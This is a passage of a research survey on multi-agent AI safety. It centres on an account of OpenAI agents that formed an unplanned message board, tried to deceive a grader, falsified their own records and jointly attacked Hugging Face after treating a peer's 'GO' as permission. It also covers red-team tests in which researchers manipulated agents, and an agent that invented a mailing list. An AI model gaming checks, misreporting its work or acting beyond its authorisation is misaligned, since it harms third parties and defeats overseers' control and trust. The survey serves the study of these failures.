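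An earlier version of the paper has a simpler example with two principals, in which two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. With the other system switched off, waiting for human approval is worth 5 and acting is worth 4. If both wait, each gets 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Waiting is therefore better if the other system waits, but acting is better if the other acts, and a system should stop waiting once it puts the chance that the other will act above two thirds. Each system's willingness to defer to its own government thus depends on what it expects the other system to do.

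These proofs show what can happen but not how often it does. The agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate and do not learn. Communication might help them agree to wait, or let them mislead one another. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) finds that designers can produce corrigible behaviour in some groups by choosing the agents' beliefs about the game and about how rational the human is.

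In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that many other safety properties fail to carry over from individual agents to groups. He cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of agents often behaved less ethically than the same model alone. He also warns that training agents to resist manipulation by other agents could tie them more closely to their current goals and so make them less corrigible.

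### From copies of one model to mixed groups

Anthropic's experiments mostly used copies of one Claude model, with similar instructions and the same starting point. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claudes, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would. The correlated errors of models from different developers also suggest this similarity.

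How much a mixture of models helps should depend on the cause of the failure. Clashes that come from a model's habits should shrink but not disappear. If the 30 agents had run on five models, each with a different branch name that 60% of its copies chose, three or four agents would have shared each name instead of 18 sharing one.

Conflicts could get worse, because a truce needs everyone's agreement. If 80% of agents are willing to make peace, all three members of a random group will be willing only 51% of the time. A forceful agent might also lock out two peaceful ones before they have worked out what is happening. The 98% for groups of only Mythos 5 agents is therefore weak evidence of how that model would fare against unfamiliar agents.

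Running agents on different models is less likely to fix overload than to fix the other failures. In the shared-server test, requesting the maximum was the best choice for any agent pursuing only its own task, regardless of its model. Forty research agents on forty different models would still have the same reason to resend their requests.

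## The OpenAI agents' message board of July 2026

Researchers put together the groups in the experiments so far, but in July 2026 a group formed unplanned when agents that OpenAI was running separately found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They spent much of that week trying to get past a check that, as far as investigators can tell, did not exist.

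Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They studied the agents' messages alongside the agents' private reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. OpenAI released its own findings the same day, 26 August, in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

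### How the group formed

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent must use that flaw to obtain a short piece of data called a flag. Some tasks have no solution because the named flaw cannot lead to the flag. The test's makers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever given a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%.

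OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents that later took part in the attack ran almost entirely on two models, about 95% on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also a public product.

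All these agents had the same owner, but the group was open in most other ways. Agents joined when they came across the message board and left when their runs ended. They had different tasks, and no orchestrator had chosen them or could vouch for them.

### The grader's imaginary check

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without solving it. Another agent later confirmed that the method gave the right flag for its own task. The agents could now have submitted correct flags, but they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that a grader would inspect how they had obtained each flag and reject any not obtained through the named flaw.

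METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had worked out. OpenAI confirms that its grader differed from the public one and calls the agents' reasoning a "failed metagame", since days of effort did not improve their scores.

The agents' belief about the grader was wrong but had some basis. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, accused the agents of making the grader up, but withdrew the charge after another reader replied that the public code does penalise answers found by an unintended route. The agents' instructions had also warned that other approaches would fail. But the agents had no evidence about which version of the grader OpenAI was running. Agents that repeated the claim after reading the same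 paper added no evidence on that point, however many of them did so.

The agents expressed different degrees of certainty in their messages. In one that OpenAI quotes, an agent wrote that a worked-out flag "may" fail. But when the board's founder handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, it described the grader without qualification as "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning that the grader would check the cause of each success. OpenAI does not date the first message, so the doubt may have been lost as agents passed the claim along, or the two agents may have disagreed.

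The newcomer accepted the claim and became the board's leading coordinator. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, agents on the board worked mostly on deceiving the grader or tampering with the test. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. The attack grew out of this work, largely as a search for information about the grader.

Because of this error, agents that had seen a worked-out flag also wrongly expected the grader to find that moment in their records and fail them whatever they did next. They called themselves "poisoned" and warned newcomers not to look at the flags.

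The agents could not easily test the belief, because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it could not report back whether it had passed. Some agents volunteered to finish early and try to send back information about the grading. One of them revealed part of the command that started the grader. Wijk and colleagues could not determine how a later, more ambitious attempt turned out.

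Better calibration alone might not have stopped the agents. Suppose an agent with a worked-out flag puts the chance of a check at $q$, and the chance that more work will find a way past it at $r$. If it submits at once, it expects to pass with probability $1-q$. If it does more work first, it expects to pass with probability

$$(1-q)+q\,r$$

With $q$ = 90% and $r$ = 5%, more work raises the agent's chance from 10% to 14.5%. With $q$ = 10%, the chance rises only from 90% to 90.5%. An agent that cares only about its score has a reason to continue in both cases. An agent that considers breaking into another company as bad as a two-point drop in that chance would continue if it were 90% sure of the check, but stop if it were 10% sure. Correcting the belief would therefore have helped most with agents that gave some weight to the harm.

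### Forecasts that failed in public

The same group corrected other mistakes quickly. The agents' computers sometimes reset without warning, and the agents wanted to know when, because they hoped a reset would let them swap their tasks for easier ones. An early theory was that a shortage of memory caused the resets, but it lost support when agents reported resets with little memory in use. After a wave of resets on 9 July, one agent announced that the resets were periodic and gave a time for the next wave. The prediction failed, and other agents soon debunked it.

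A later forecast had more influence. After two large waves around the start of 11 July, another agent assumed that the interval between them would repeat. It warned other agents and persuaded some to bring their plans forward. The next wave came much later than predicted.

Both forecasts rested on a handful of events, which is weaker evidence than the agents had about the grader. Yet the forecasts were proved wrong within a day or so, while the belief about the grader persisted. Each forecast gave a time, so every agent on the board could see whether it had come true. In the model of errors passing along a chain, the chance of correction was high for claims about resets and close to zero for the claim about the grader, although the same agents judged both. These are only two anecdotes, and Wijk and colleagues did not measure how often the board's false claims were corrected.

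### Assignments from an agent nobody appointed

No one appointed the coordinator. It had the founder's notes and a large budget, and it reasoned that it should delegate instead of owning everything. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Its share was nearer 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators took over. These figures are rough because they rely on two different ways of counting assignments.

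An agent on the board could easily be working for the coordinator without having heard from it, because agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

The group did not depend on this one agent, though. It was not a main coordinator of the attack, and it seemed to lose interest when agents found no link between Hugging Face and the test. Early on 12 July many agents stopped at once, probably because something outside the group shut them down. All 11 agents that the analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by then, and activity fell sharply. So many ordinary members also stopped that the logs cannot show whether activity fell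 because the group lost its coordinators or because it lost so many members.

Some of the delegated work could ruin an agent's own task. The coordinator asked long-running agents to act as recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that carried this risk. One agent tried to force a reset and never returned. Another promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. A recruiter told the agent that it was already poisoned and so had no score to lose, while the result would help hundreds of others. The agent decided to honour its promise, but Wijk and colleagues are not certain that it ran the experiment.

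If METR is right about the grader, the recruiter's argument was false. A poisoned agent could still have passed by submitting the flag it had, so it was giving up a success it did not know was available. The agent that first proposed sending back information about the grading was less willing and called off its own attempt, because it judged the risk to its task too high for the small benefit.

Agents also developed commands such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid spoiling one another's work. These worked well in one case, when a shared file vanished while its owner was silent. A teammate with a copy looked up how others had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, heard no veto and restored the file. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. If its peers looked at the board once every ten minutes, each had less than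 a 7% chance of seeing the proposal in time, so silence under such a rule is very weak evidence of consent. Other agents ignored holds, and one complained that somebody had changed its work despite its order to wait.

Agents on the board could give each other permission as easily as they shared work. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it thought it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. The second agent had no more right to attack Hugging Face than the first. This goes beyond Tomašev and colleagues' "zone of indifference", because the agent had examined the action and objected to it before accepting a peer's approval.

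Checking the sender's identity would not have solved this, because a signature can show who gave an order but not whether the sender had the authority to give it. Agents began signing important messages after one accidentally posted under another's name on 13 July, and 19 of them sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day.

Deference sometimes restrained agents too. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board to consent to the plan or veto it. Another agent, which had found the first way into Hugging Face, vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the agent that had proposed it complied.

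### Why nearly everyone joined

Early on 11 July, an agent showed that an attack on Hugging Face could succeed, and a second agent reproduced the result. The share of agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. The 90% figure covers the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them may have taken part only briefly.

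To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that started during the busiest hour. Each agent could have more than one motive.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
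| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software in the task | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The analysis assigned each agent an average of 3.7 motives, so a motive's presence does not show that it mattered much. When limited to one main motive per agent, the analysis assigned understanding the grader to about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or earlier attempts to about 30%. The investigators did not have time to inspect the classifications closely, and they think the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

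Direct assignments seem to have mattered less than one might expect from the coordinator's many messages. Most agents needed no order because they already shared the belief that made the attack look worthwhile. They also knew that the attack went beyond their task. One reasoned that it was out of scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found one that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out, and OpenAI quotes others that withdrew. But none of them is known to have warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One thought that reporting exposed login details was not its task, and others saw no way to reach anyone, though they did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

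These agents' silence does not show that agents in general would stay silent. They had no obvious way to report a problem, and the ones on the board may have been less inclined than most to report one. A fairer test would give agents a reporting tool and include some with no interest in cheating.

### Four explanations

The clearest numbers concern impossible tasks. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Agents had also behaved in similar ways before on tasks that did not involve hacking. OpenAI's technical report traces the first message between agents to a training run on 12 May, when an agent could not open a protein database file it needed and left a note asking others for it. A few days earlier, an agent with an unworkable spreadsheet task had tried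 to get around its restrictions.

Yet most agents with unsolved tasks never joined the board. Only about 1,200 agents joined, while more than 4,400 had an unsolved task if OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly. The limit on each agent's reasoning seems to have made a difference, since OpenAI found that participation was higher when agents could reason more. OpenAI set those limits, so this comparison is less likely than the others to reflect differences between the agents themselves.

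Another possible cause is training. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among agents using an official collaboration tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to settings without the tool. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, because OpenAI has no comparable model trained without the collaborative training.

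The models were also training while earlier message boards were active. A critical commentary, *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, argues that this created a feedback loop in which agents learned misbehaviour from the boards. OpenAI says that training reinforced the use of improvised channels. If that is the main cause, removing these channels during training could help even if collaborative training continued.

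Peer influence may have made the attack grow quickly, but agents rushed to join after a demonstration that it worked. An agent could have joined for that reason alone, regardless of what its peers were doing. The posted "GO" is better evidence of peer influence because it gave no new information about whether the attack was right or would succeed.

Anderson points to selection, as agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The board therefore collected agents that were easy to persuade, which would also help explain why nobody reported it. But selection cannot explain the timing. The 533 agents had been on the board for hours and most had been doing other things, so something must have changed on 11 July.

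In the most plausible account, impossible tasks, long budgets and selection determined which agents were on the board, and the shared belief and the demonstration turned them towards Hugging Face. Training is the most likely reason they treated strangers as colleagues, but this is the least tested part of the account.

Rerunning the agents without their peers' messages, as in the test for an information cascade, could separate some of these causes. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this, and perhaps nobody inside can either, because the company has deactivated the research model and ended its own researchers' access to it.

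In one related test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that customers use. But such a reduction may protect against a group less well than against a single agent. If a safeguard cut the share of agents that would attack from 50% to 0.5%, a group of 1,200 would still contain about six such agents, and in July one agent's discovery led hundreds of others to join in.

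### Rebuilding the week from logs

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They reconstructed the group's behaviour by matching messages on the board to transcripts of what each agent read, thought and did. The transcripts show whether an agent saw a message before it acted, which the board alone cannot.

The order of events was hard to establish because the transcripts gave only a start and an end time for each agent. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to see a clock and estimated the times in between. To check the method, they hid known times and estimated them from their neighbours. The typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, in a stretch with few known times. The estimates are accurate enough to show the rush to join on 11 July, but not always to determine which of two agents had an idea first.

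They also tested whether they had enough transcripts by drawing 100 messages at random and searching for the agent that had written each one. With the final set of about 1,300 transcripts, they identified the likely author of 99. In an earlier test with about 285 transcripts, only 3 of 15 sampled messages about the attack came from agents in the set, and a larger check by OpenAI later put the share at about a quarter.

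The missing transcripts changed the investigators' interpretation as well as the numbers. Until the third visit, they thought a word in many messages referred to a phase of some large project, but it was the coordinator's name. With the smaller set of transcripts, they could have described the board's activity in detail and still missed who was directing much of it.

OpenAI selected most of the transcripts in the final set by searching for agents that had used the board. That is the right way to study what the group did, but it leaves out agents that had the same tasks and never joined. Without those agents, the investigators cannot say how much an impossible task or a long budget raised the chance of joining, and more transcripts selected the same way would not help.

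### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three investigators to read in six days. They therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed sub-agents of their own. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. The study therefore relied on a chain of delegation with some of the same weaknesses as the one it examined.

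One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described an agent that had used stolen login details and an innocent-looking label to submit malicious code, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case. Much like the attackers, it accepted the message board's authority, and it suggested that the first analysis agent might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because the board had approved it.

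GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but are not confident they would have noticed. Commenters on the LessWrong copy asked why Wijk and colleagues had not used models from other developers. Using them would have reduced the risk of collusion, though models from different companies still share many errors.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The message counts come from simple text searches, and the tracing exercise supports the claim that the transcripts are nearly complete. The figure of 700 attackers and the findings about motives come from an AI classifier. The weakest findings concern rare events. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which the investigators judged only three to six to be real. They could check the hits but had no practical way to count the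 cases the search missed.

A firm in the same position could also use the planted-error method on its analysis agents, by planting a few known cases in its logs and counting how many the agents find. If they found 12 of 20, the firm would know that the agents miss roughly 40% of such cases and could adjust its counts.

### Two reports, one set of logs

OpenAI and the outside investigators agree on the main events, on the imaginary check, and on the importance of impossible tasks. They differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues put more weight on the search for information about the grader. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Wijk and colleagues found both motives in most agents.

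The two reports' agreement is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be, because both draw on OpenAI's logs and the outside investigation partly informed the company's own report. OpenAI also limited the outside investigators to seven questions and mostly to 7–13 July, which excluded the earlier message boards, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the origins of the behaviour in training. It could remove any non-public information from their report.

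Some LessWrong commenters concluded that the investigation was not independent at all, because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The investigators admit that they were aware of this pressure and that it affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. In OpenAI's favour, it invited them back twice and gave them far more data after they reported that the first sets were incomplete. The limits on scope are the more serious weakness, because they ruled out the questions about training that the competing explanations depend on.

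The logs surprised at least one investigator. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that she had expected a few agents trying to steal answers. She now regards the incident as more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That is her personal judgement, and it depends on a forecast of how quickly agents will improve, which cannot be tested against the logs.

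OpenAI's staff had also failed to combine what they knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. One internal team had seen message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, responders to a security alert linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. When agents caused an outage on 4 July, the leaders handling it did not grasp that a message board existed or why it mattered. As in a hidden-profile test, others in the organisation knew decisive facts that the people making the decision did not.

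OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what had happened, so the claim is weaker evidence that the system would catch a different kind of incident.

Despite its limits, this reconstruction had an advantage that would be missing in most open systems, because one company held every transcript. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to forty firms, each firm would have had transcripts from about thirty agents on average. The investigators mistook the coordinator for a project even with transcripts from almost ten times that many.

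## Agents among strangers: live tests and public agent networks

The agents on the message board of July 2026 did not know one another, but they all belonged to OpenAI. When agents deal with people and with other owners' agents, they also have to work out who is making a request and whether they have the right to make it. Researchers have watched agents attempt this in a small laboratory group, on a public network with tens of thousands of members, and in the AI Village, where agents also rely on notes they wrote days or weeks earlier.

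### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to trick six agents. Each agent had its own virtual computer, an email account, access to a group chat, and memory files it could edit. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Every agent had an owner who could overrule it, but anyone in the chat could send it requests. The guidance for the agents' software advises against giving strangers that kind of access, so the test shows what can happen when owners ignore the advice.

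Most of the eleven published cases involve one person and one agent, but in a few the agents also passed requests or beliefs to one another. In one of these, a researcher suggested writing a constitution for the chat with Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added "holidays" on which Ash had to behave in certain ways, including one on which it was supposed to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused such instructions about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording them until it complied. Ash sent manipulative emails to another agent, Flux, and removed several people from the chat because the document listed them as banned. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash explained it and gave them the link without being told to. Shapira and colleagues do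 not report whether any other agent then obeyed the rules.

This document could change after agents had accepted it, whereas a planted error stays the same as it spreads. An agent that read the rules on the first day and found them harmless would have approved the page without seeing its later contents. Ash's memory contained an instruction to follow the rules but did not record who could rewrite them.

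The second case came after the two weeks ended. A researcher posed as Ash's owner and told it that a man called Haman Harasha was trying to harm him and all Jews. (The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther.) The researcher asked Ash to warn all its email contacts and to get other agents to write about the threat on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list, and others too. It failed to post on Moltbook only because its account was suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, people in the lab were asking about the message.

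Ash had earlier caught an impostor using its owner's name in a shared channel, because the account number did not match. In a new private conversation, Ash had no record of that suspicion and accepted the name. Checking the sender's identity would have reassured the people who received the warning, because the emails really did come from Ash, but the impostor was the one instructing it. In the market study, the demand agent could also confirm that a message came from the vendor's agent without learning who had given that agent its instructions.

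In another test, however, an agent refused more than 14 versions of a request to broadcast a fake system notice or drop its safety rules. Those requests looked like technical attacks, while the false alarm was an ordinary request that seemed to come from the owner.

The third case began by accident, when two agents seemed to be stuck replying to each other. Their owner panicked and took Flux offline mid-conversation, but a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop. When one of them asked Ash to compare notes with Flux, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and publicly posted its source code for comparison. Ash worked out what was happening but did not step in, and Flux took about six minutes to recover. In a later attempt, a researcher asked each agent to reply to whatever the other wrote. They continued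 for about an hour, designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and then stopped by themselves.

The owner paid for that hour, although someone else had started it. The accident also shows that an agent can disappear before finishing a task. Another agent that had delegated work to Flux could not have known whether Flux was slow, had refused, or no longer existed.

### Agreement that adds no evidence

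Two further tests, outside the eleven main cases, involved the Claude agents, Doug and Mira. A researcher emailed both agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both correctly refused to believe it. They then checked by messaging the owner's chat account, and received a reply saying it was still him.

A thief would have given the same reply as the owner, so the reply should have left the odds that the account was stolen almost unchanged. One agent described the other's agreement as "good redundancy", but both relied on the same account, so they were counting almost worthless evidence twice. The agents were right that the account had not been stolen, but if it had been, the same check would have led them to trust the thief.

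In the other test, Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, but Mira moved it. After the two read each other's summaries, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira promised to refuse in future. The researchers found no record of this promise in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

None of these cases shows how often agents fail. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, which a single successful attempt can prove, and they did not record every failed attempt. People also started most of the agents' actions.

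### Counting cascades on Moltbook

Ash also encountered an agent from outside the lab. After Ash wiped its email software to protect a researcher's secret and wrote about this on Moltbook, the outside agent put it on a list of "arrests" for stealing login details, although the researcher had asked for the deletion. The lab had Ash's logs, but someone else owned the accuser's.

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit and meant only for agents, opened on 28 January 2026. In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) analysed roughly its first three weeks, with 90,704 active agents and more than 2.7 million interactions. They looked for phrases of two to five words that at least two agents had used, and counted the earliest post with a phrase as the source and all later ones as its spread. They call each such set of posts a cascade, but it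 is not an information cascade in the sense of the 1992 model. Nobody knows whether the later agents saw the first post, let alone whether they ignored their own evidence.

The method found 10,323 cascades, of which 317 concerned skills (add-on instructions that agents can install) and 6 concerned ways of behaving. The other 10,000 were phrases. Such a round number suggests that the search had a cap. Most cascades were small compared with the largest. Above a size of 104, the chance that a cascade exceeds size $x$ falls roughly as

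$$\left(\frac{x}{104}\right)^{-1.57}$$

so cascades ten times as large are about 37 times as rare. That is still common enough for Yee and Koh to warn that a rare, very large one could carry harmful content to many agents before anyone notices.

They also estimated how the probability $P$ that an agent adopts a phrase depends on how many times, $x$, it has encountered it:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=-4.88+0.328\,x-0.0074\,x^2$$

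This gives a probability of 0.8% with no exposures, 9% after ten and 22% after twenty. Yee and Koh call this saturation because each exposure adds less to the log odds than the one before. But the probability rises by more with each exposure until about the thirteenth.

Their second analysis instead links each additional exposure to a 47% lower rate of adoption, which would be a roughly 600-fold drop over ten exposures. One explanation is that the agents most inclined to use a phrase do so early, so only reluctant agents go on to accumulate many exposures. Unlike OpenAI's transcripts, the archive also contains only what agents posted, not what they read, so researchers have to guess what each agent was exposed to.

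### Why the group threads scored worse

Yee and Koh then asked whether agents solved technical problems better together. From 60,045 technical threads, they picked 164 in which at least three agents wrote at least five comments over at least half an hour. They compared each with up to five single-agent threads of similar length from the same part of the site.

The groups did worse, with a Cohen's *d* of −0.88. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. The published test result of −11.21 is consistent with comparing each group thread with its own matches, since −11.21/√164 = −0.88. If those differences follow a bell curve, the group thread scored lower than its matches about 81% of the time.

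The measure behind the lower score matters more than the size of the gap. Yee and Koh automatically rated threads from 0 to 1 and counted scores of 0.5 or more as successes. Only 11 of the 164 group threads reached that threshold.

| Part of the score | Weight | Average in the 11 successes | Average in the other 153 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains code | 30% | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Comment quality (length and tone) | 30% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
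| Contains tests | 20% | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Code has valid syntax | 20% | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Total | 100% | 0.68 | 0.15 |

A thread without code can score at most 0.3, even if its advice solves the problem. Most group threads had no code, and threads could be selected even if nobody had asked for any. Yee and Koh attribute the gap to the cost of coordination, but they acknowledge that the groups may have been discussing harder problems. Successful threads also had more participants (21.0 on average, compared with 9.4), which does not fit the idea that every extra agent gets in the way. However, this may just be because somebody is more likely to post code when more agents participate.

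The figure is therefore weak evidence that groups solve problems worse than single agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same tasks and computing budget, so their comparison is much better suited to that question.

### Who was posting?

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents in its first days, but a security breach revealed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled them and that people could post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. The software behind most Moltbook agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap.

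Li classified agents by how regularly they posted, dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Agents with a ratio below 0.5 were classed as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a ratio of 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3, although both sets average four hours. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% were classed as human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six topics that had made headlines, such as agents claiming consciousness or founding a religion, and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

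After a shutdown of about 44 hours, owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that agents with irregular timing tended to have attentive owners, but it doesn't show that the owners dictated the posts.

Timing can mislead about whether a person or a program wrote a message. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of its data and found that 99 had irregular timing. Yet their typical gaps were under four minutes, and one agent acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. Unlike Li's, this analysis counted comments as well as posts, but it shows that a program's timing can be irregular too. Messages written by a person can also appear at regular intervals,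 since an owner can write one and schedule it to go out every four hours.

Other evidence points to heavy human involvement. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites a finding that activity peaked during North American and European business hours. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), 10a Labs found spam campaigns that reached about 5,000 posts in a minute. It also stresses that even an agent left to itself follows beliefs and posting rules its owner wrote. People clearly steered a large share of Moltbook, but Li's 54.8% is a rough estimate of that share.

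This weakens the cascade results as evidence about agents. A phrase that seems to pass from agent to agent may have passed between owners who read the same news story, or one owner may have put it into hundreds of accounts. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments.

The breach and shutdown also drove many agents off the network. Li found that 75.4% of the agents that had looked autonomous at first never posted again during the longer study period. Any that had promised to do something for another agent left it undone, and only their owners could have explained why.

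Agents on Moltbook show little sign of having formed common beliefs. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, found that negative posts attracted more replies, but most of these were neutral and sentiment hardly carried over to later days. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) likewise found that no agent stayed influential for long and no stable consensus formed, and attributes both to the lack of a shared memory. A false claim on such a network may reach many agents and then fade, because nothing makes them return to it.

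### The list that never existed

Agents in the AI Village return to old claims. AI Village explains that whenever an agent acts, it sees the memory notes it has written and recent messages from the group chat. If one agent makes a claim in the chat and the others note it down, they keep seeing it long after the original message has dropped out of the recent chat.

In spring 2025, four agents were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*, the agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told another, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name matched the list. By then the agents had recorded the list in their memories, and the file seemed to confirm it. All four searched for the contacts for four days, two hours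 a day, even though people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline of the project, adds that o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that did not exist.

Eventually the agents tried to rebuild the list from their own email. One version contained the agents themselves and the project's help desk. If they had stopped there, a later agent could have opened a real file of contacts and found no trace of the original mistake.

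A single correction is unlikely to clear an error like this, because every copy has to be deleted. Suppose each agent has an 80% chance of deleting its note after a correction. The chance that all four delete it is 0.8⁴, or 41%. In the other 59% of cases, at least one agent still has the note and can repeat it in the chat, where the others may write it down again.

Agents also joined and left during the project. GPT-4.1 had written the story, but the organisers replaced it with o4-mini, which could not find a complete draft because the text was scattered over several documents. o4-mini still announced that the story was about 4,500 words long, which was a guess. Three days later, the organisers replaced o4-mini as well. An agent that takes over a task without a usable record has to ask, search or guess.

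An agent can make false claims even when its memory contains the correct information. In the campaign that presented Heifer International's refusal as an endorsement, Claude Opus 4.1 had received and recorded its own rejection from the charity. Its notes also contained another agent's claim that Heifer had provided "social proof", and nothing marked which note was a letter from the charity and which was the other agent's interpretation. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that Opus went on to write that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it worldwide.

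### A loan and a relayed request

Newer models have had related problems involving strangers. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by someone who followed the Village online, reconstructs a dispute from August 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on a prediction market and was due to repay it. On 6 August, somebody broke into its account and sent most of the money away. A user then asked another agent, Claude Opus 4.5, to tell Opus 4.6 to send what remained to the lender. Opus 4.5 passed the request on to the agents' chat and to a second user. Opus 4.6 refused to act on a relayed request to move money and told the user to email it directly.

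That was a sensible answer to a request from someone it could not identify. But Opus 4.5 did not tell the second user about the refusal. When it reread that conversation the next day, it found only the request to send everything. The request was genuine, but Opus 4.5 did not remember writing it and, because the record was incomplete, wondered if someone had impersonated it.

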